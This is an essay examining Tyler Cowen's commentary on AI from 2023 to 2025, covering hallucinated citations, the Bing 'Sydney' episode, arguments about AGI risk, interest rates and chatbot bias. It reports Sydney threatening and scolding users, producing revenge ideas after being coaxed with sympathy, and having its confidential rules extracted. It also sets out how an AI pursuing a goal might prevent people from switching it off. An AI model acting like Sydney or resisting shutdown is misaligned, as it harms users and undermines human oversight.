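In April 2025 Buchanan and her colleagues put their old prompts to GPT-4o, this time with web search. She reported in Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) that at least a third of the references were not real. The model also drew on sites like Investopedia when the prompt had asked for published papers. One user objected on Twitter that GPT-4o was a bad model that they almost never used. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025), Buchanan took the point seriously and wondered whether people would come to blame such errors on the user, as they would blame someone who tried to drill a hole with a screwdriver. In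 May 2026, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues) reported large-scale evidence of non-existent citations in research.

The number of fake references in papers depends on how many researchers use chatbots and how carefully they check, as well as how often the programs invent references. So the models may well have improved in the meantime. Cowen never gave a date for the fix, but the GPT-4o test suggests that the problem lasted at least two years after his prediction.

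Even when Buchanan expected fake citations to end soon, she did not expect hallucinations in general to end with them. Searching for a fake paper's title will usually expose it. The invented collaborations that Cowen noticed are harder to expose, because no record shows that two people never worked together.

She also pointed out that a human research assistant would not cite papers that don't exist. People used to checking human work may therefore not look for such mistakes, which could matter even for someone with Cowen's assistants and editors.

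## How did Cowen respond to Bing's chatbot and to fears about AI?

On 7 February 2023, about a month after Cowen had defended hallucinations, Microsoft announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing. It ran on an OpenAI model and could search the web for current information. Within a week, early users were posting odd replies that went beyond factual errors. One user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Simon Willison, a programmer who collected such exchanges on his weblog, reported that the chatbot gave the date as 12 February 2023 but maintained that the film, due in December 2022, wasn't out yet. It then insisted that the year was 2022 and scolded the user. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the chatbot's confidential rules, which gave its code name as Sydney. The chatbot wrote to him that those rules were more important than not harming him.

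Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, spent about two hours with Bing's chatbot. He asked how it would take revenge on von Hagen if no rules applied, and it produced several paragraphs of ideas, which vanished before he could take a screenshot. Scolding it didn't work, so he opened a new session and sympathized with it, which worked much better. The chatbot described an opposite of itself called Venom, which might invent embarrassing stories about Kevin Liu, who first revealed the chatbot's name, Sydney. Later Thompson called Sydney a girl and refused to apologize, and it replied that he was not a good person and ended the conversation.

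Thompson did not think Sydney was sentient, but he called the encounter the most surprising computer experience of his life. He had been writing about the chatbot's factual errors the day before, but now he thought the focus on facts missed the point. Its web searches annoyed him because they interrupted the character.

Around 15 February, in the Marginal Revolution post *From Bing to Sydney*, Cowen shared long excerpts from Thompson's piece and told readers that they should definitely read it. He added only that the Romantic notion of the "daemon" had truly come to life, and didn't explain what he meant. Goethe used the word for a force, neither good nor evil, that works through certain people and carries them past reason, while Socrates used it for a voice that warned him against mistakes. Either meaning would suit Thompson's mood, but Cowen was describing what Sydney was like to talk to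 and didn't say whether anything had gone wrong. A week later, none of the posts on Marginal Revolution was about Bing.

### Was Sydney working as intended?

Cowen gave a fuller answer on 7 March, on Tim O'Brien's Bloomberg podcast. In *Artificial Intelligence vs. Humanity*, O'Brien (2023) asked him whether bad questions or something in the programming had made Sydney so feisty. Cowen replied that he saw the exchanges as "an example of AI alignment, not a problem." He said reporters had wanted a viral story full of emotional overreaction and kept asking until they got one. He compared the chatbot to a mirror, and to a collective unconscious that people can tap with varying skill. He said he could use the same skill to get it to explain floating exchange rates.

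This explains part of the most famous case. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality, and a program that continues text will naturally continue that with dark wishes. But the chatbot then declared its love for Roose and, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's summary in *Should GPT exist?*, kept steering the conversation back to that subject. The mirror theory fits the case of the person who asked about *Avatar* even less well, because that person only wanted to see a film.

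Alignment also concerns what the makers intend, and Microsoft's behavior is good evidence of its intentions. Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023) quoted the company's explanation that chats of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke odd replies. Microsoft soon limited each conversation to five questions, which suggests that Bing was not working as intended.

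Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, posted a collection of these exchanges under the title *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. He was surprised by how badly Microsoft and OpenAI seemed to have trained the chatbot, since many of its failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. He feared the explanation was that Bing used a larger model, and that this kind of behavior is harder to remove from larger models. In a comment on the post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed instead that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned GPT-4 on sample dialogues, without the training on human ratings that had made ChatGPT polite. Gwern later added that this had turned out to be right. Sydney is therefore better evidence of what a company in a hurry will release than of the general problem with large models that Hubinger feared.

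Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, held the view closest to Cowen's. He wanted to keep the phrase "dangerous alignment failure" for cases where somebody actually gets hurt or gets help with something like fraud. He thought that if researchers used it for every sulky reply, the public would soon dismiss it.

In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the most convincing reading. He guessed that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before, which is close to Cowen's comparison to a mirror. He thought it posed no risk of global catastrophe and might be easy to fix. He was disturbed that nobody had clearly explained why it behaved this way, while companies were racing to build bigger systems by the same method. Cowen's comparison doesn't explain why a model that learned from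 text containing both helpful librarians and jealous lovers would imitate one rather than the other, and its makers need to know which one a customer will get.

### Why Cowen did not expect AI to turn on people

Cowen had doubts about AGI risk before Sydney. In a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews, excerpted in New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023), he described the worry as one about an AGI that "may pulp us into paperclips". (The paperclips come from a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making them uses up everything else, people included.) He found it an interesting historical question how the effective altruism movement had come to combine this worry with fighting malaria. In an interview with the magazine *The Point*, he said he had never been convinced that AI would destroy the world. He recommended the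 interview on the blog in late February, and The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quoted it.

Cowen gave his reasons in his post *AGI risk and Austrian subjectivism* (2023), shortly before he posted the Thompson excerpts. Austrian economics is a school that began in Vienna in the 1870s. Its subjectivism holds that values and costs exist only in people's minds, so economists have to explain what people do by what they want and believe. Cowen considered this the least fruitful of the Austrian insights and thought the Austrians had oversold it, but he still attributed part of his skepticism to it.

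Cowen was optimistic about what AI would be able to do, but he didn't think it would ever acquire an "internal" voice or a subjective point of view, however capable it became. People who worry about AGI seemed to him to be "behaviorists in all but name", who see a machine do smart things and conclude that it is smart. He stressed that huge differences remain between a very capable AI and a self-conscious creature such as a human, a dog or an octopus. He didn't understand how consciousness arose, and perhaps nobody does, but he saw "zero evidence" that AI was heading toward it. This was one of the reasons he didn't expect a super-powerful AI to wake up one morning and decide to kill everybody.

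Cowen also worried about ordinary malfunction. He worried about alignment the way he worried about his car brakes on a slippery road or power blackouts in Pakistan. Because people can't see how an AI arrives at its output, he expected many failures that would be hard to understand. He would therefore put an AI in charge of a swarm of military drones but not of nuclear weapons.

The step from "no inner life" to "won't try to kill us" is weak. A chess program presumably has no inner life either, but it is a strong opponent because it searches for moves that lead to a win, including moves that stop you from winning. Suppose an AI system were as good at finding ways to reach some goal in the world. People could get in its way by changing the goal or switching it off, so preventing them from doing so would be a useful step toward almost any goal, even if the system didn't hate anyone. Bad brakes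 are different because they do nothing to stop a mechanic from fixing them.

Cowen also used chess as an example when he talked to O'Brien, saying that chess computers are incredibly good but don't threaten people or steal their pieces. But a chess program can only make legal moves, so it has no way to steal a piece. A program that can send emails, spend money and run code has many more options, some of which its makers won't have thought of. Whether future systems would pursue goals in this way was an open question in February 2023. Karnofsky wrote that people could argue about whether AIs "want" or "feel" things, or aim for them, but that nobody knew. Cowen's argument settles, at most, whether AIs feel things.

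Cowen made his next major statement in late March, in an essay that The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He argued that most Americans had spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with their country dominant and no radical technological change. He thought AI was ending that and nobody could foresee what would follow, so he distrusted anyone whose reasoning had made them confident of doom.

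The writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a long reply, *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, and two of his readers made the objection about consciousness. One, commenting on his newsletter, pointed out that foragers with no concept of extinction wiped out most of the large mammals that people have driven to extinction, more than ten thousand years ago. Another, on the forum LessWrong, was puzzled that Cowen of all people didn't see the point, because the case for doom is so similar to market dynamics. That is a good argument to put to someone with a background in Austrian economics, since Friedrich Hayek, the school's best-known member, spent much of his career explaining how markets produce results that no mind intended.

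In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner rejected both shutting AI down and simply pressing ahead. He compared these options to permanent lockdown and letting the virus spread unchecked during Covid. He thought the sensible response to Covid was to speed up vaccines, and he proposed a similar crash program for alignment. Cowen had told O'Brien that he would rather accelerate AI than slow it down, and that regulators didn't yet know enough to write good rules. Aschenbrenner's plan is compatible with most of that, but only someone who thinks the danger is more serious than a problem like bad brakes would fund it.

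### How much can intelligence do?

A few days before the post on subjectivism, Cowen had endorsed a different argument, by the political writer Richard Hanania, that was excerpted on Marginal Revolution. Hanania suggested that extra intelligence soon stops helping with most problems, because they are either too easy or too hard. In his example, someone with an IQ of 120 will say something more sensible about how to bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but a person with an IQ of 160 may not improve on that. And no amount of intelligence will make Xi Jinping resign and move to America.

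Cowen largely agreed and called it a Hayekian point. Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, so no central planner, however clever, can collect it. Cowen made a similar argument to O'Brien, saying that the world is decentralized, that even a smarter GPT would have trouble commandeering real resources, and that smarter people often aren't more effective. He worried more about *Her*, a film in which a man's AI companion grows bored with him and leaves, than about the end of the world. He also worried greatly about what foreign militaries would do with AI.

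Hanania's examples show that some tasks are out of reach, but an AI could do enormous damage without managing any of them. The danger depends on how much intelligence helps with tasks like breaking into computers or designing a virus, and returns to intelligence could diminish slowly for those tasks even if they vanish in Chinese politics. The IQ scale also covers only the human range. In chess, which Cowen had used a few weeks earlier to show how quickly AI can improve, programs kept improving well past the best human.

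Cowen added an analogy from basketball. He wrote that LeBron James isn't the best shooter or rebounder, but is great because he combines all his abilities. AGI, "which I don't think will happen, either", would be more like the league's best free-throw shooter, he wrote. That comparison fits a specialized system such as a chess program, but it's odd for AGI, which is meant to have general intelligence.

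A day or two after the Sydney post, Marginal Revolution shared a paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues, who had found that language models with at least 22 billion parameters could avoid some harmful output, such as stereotypes, if simply told to. Cowen also asked people who worry about AGI risk whether the upside wasn't far greater than the risk. He didn't believe an AI could gain the power they feared, but argued that if it could, it might also make new worlds and fill them with people.

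The arithmetic doesn't much support his argument. If that future has value V and the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected value is (1 − p)V. Reducing p by one percentage point is then worth 1% of V, which grows as V does. A huge upside is a reason to build such an AI eventually, but if waiting a few years made success more likely, the same upside would also be a reason to wait.

### What did interest rates imply?

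Around January 10, Cowen had shared a long excerpt from an essay by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish on Marginal Revolution, under the heading "Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?" They argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high, whether investors expected it to go well or badly. But real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either such AI was a long way off or the markets were badly wrong.

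People have little reason to save now if they expect to be ten times richer in 2040, and even less if they expect to be dead by then. If enough investors expect either outcome, they will save less and borrow more, which raises interest rates.

Economists often write this as r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate and g is the yearly growth of consumption. ρ is impatience, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%. If AI were about to raise growth to 20% a year, the rate would be 21%. The risk of extinction is added to ρ because it is another reason not to wait. A 50% chance of extinction within 30 years is equivalent to a risk of about 2.3% a year, which raises the rate from 3% to 5.3%.

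But a 10% chance over the same 30 years adds only about 0.35 percentage points. Bond yields often move that much for other reasons, and a 10% chance of extinction would still be appalling. So low rates are decent evidence that investors didn't expect explosive growth or near-certain doom, but poor evidence about the moderate risks that many worried people have in mind. The formula is also too imprecise to detect those risks. Long-term inflation-protected US government bonds were paying roughly 1.5% that month, half of what the formula gives with my ordinary-looking numbers.

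Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimated that anyone who could prove the markets wrong could make $1 trillion or more from US government bonds alone. Such a person could borrow cheaply now, or bet that rates will rise. For someone who expects extinction, though, the bet pays off only if other investors become frightened while there is still time to spend the winnings.

Cowen called the three "favorite thinkers of mine" but didn't say whether they had convinced him. He was pleased that they had also written a companion piece on Cowen's Third Law, which is that all propositions about real interest rates are wrong.

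### Biased chatbots and China

In early February, many American conservatives complained that ChatGPT leaned left. It would not, for example, write a poem praising Donald Trump. In the post *LLMs and censorship*, Cowen told them to hope that OpenAI would thrive anyway. He compared ChatGPT to early radio, when it made sense to want radio to succeed and stay fairly free of regulation, whoever was talking on the first channel. He wrote that chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Baidu were on the way, and that "in well under a year" there would be products of every kind built on ChatGPT. People could already pay someone a small sum to build them a Jordan Peterson bot.

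Later the same day he found a CNBC report that Microsoft planned to let companies launch chatbots under their own names, and he teased readers who had been upset that morning. David Rozado's cheap right-wing model appeared about a week later and seemed to prove him right, but it was a retrained OpenAI model, so it still depended on the company that conservatives were complaining about. Cowen was right that many chatbots would come, including ones that anybody can download and alter. But the complaints continued even after there were many chatbots to choose from. In July 2025 Trump, by then president again, signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

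Cowen made a much bolder claim in the same post, that the West had "just won a huge soft power and propaganda battle with China". He expected Chinese people to use Western chatbots, if necessary through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. He also suspected that Baidu's model would need Western texts to be competitive, and that Western ways of thinking would come with them even if the censors removed every mention of Tiananmen Square. He wrote, with a question mark, that he believed people in China had free access to ChatGPT, but OpenAI didn't offer it there. By the end of the week he had linked to a story about a Chinese chatbot that was censored and shut down after its launch.

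It was too early to announce a winner. In October 2025 Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, said that the company relied heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, and called it very good, fast and cheap. Airbnb was using it, along with several other models, for customer service. Airbnb isn't absorbing the Communist Party's worldview by answering customers with a Chinese model, so this doesn't refute Cowen's point about Western texts. But he underestimated China when he assumed that people would mostly be using Western models.

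### AGI after all

Cowen later reversed his forecast that AGI would not happen. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, he wrote on the blog that he thought it was AGI. He invited readers to ask it lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. Gary Marcus called this a fantasy in the same article where he brought up the Bacon post. Three months later, o3 gave Cowen the answer about Berthold Lasker with the invented references.

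He was no more alarmed than before. In the 2025 post he argued that AGI was not much of a social event in itself, because people would need a long time to learn to use it properly, and he didn't expect stock and bond prices to move much. In 2023 he had similarly compared ChatGPT to the printing press when talking to O'Brien, and expected its main effects to take a long time.

His test for AGI had changed, though. In February 2023 he had criticized people who think that an AI is smart if it can do smart things. By April 2025 he was asking o3 questions and judging it by its answers. He could still hold that o3 has no inner voice, because that argument never depended on how capable AI became. For the same reason, the argument can't be used to judge how dangerous a more capable AI would be.
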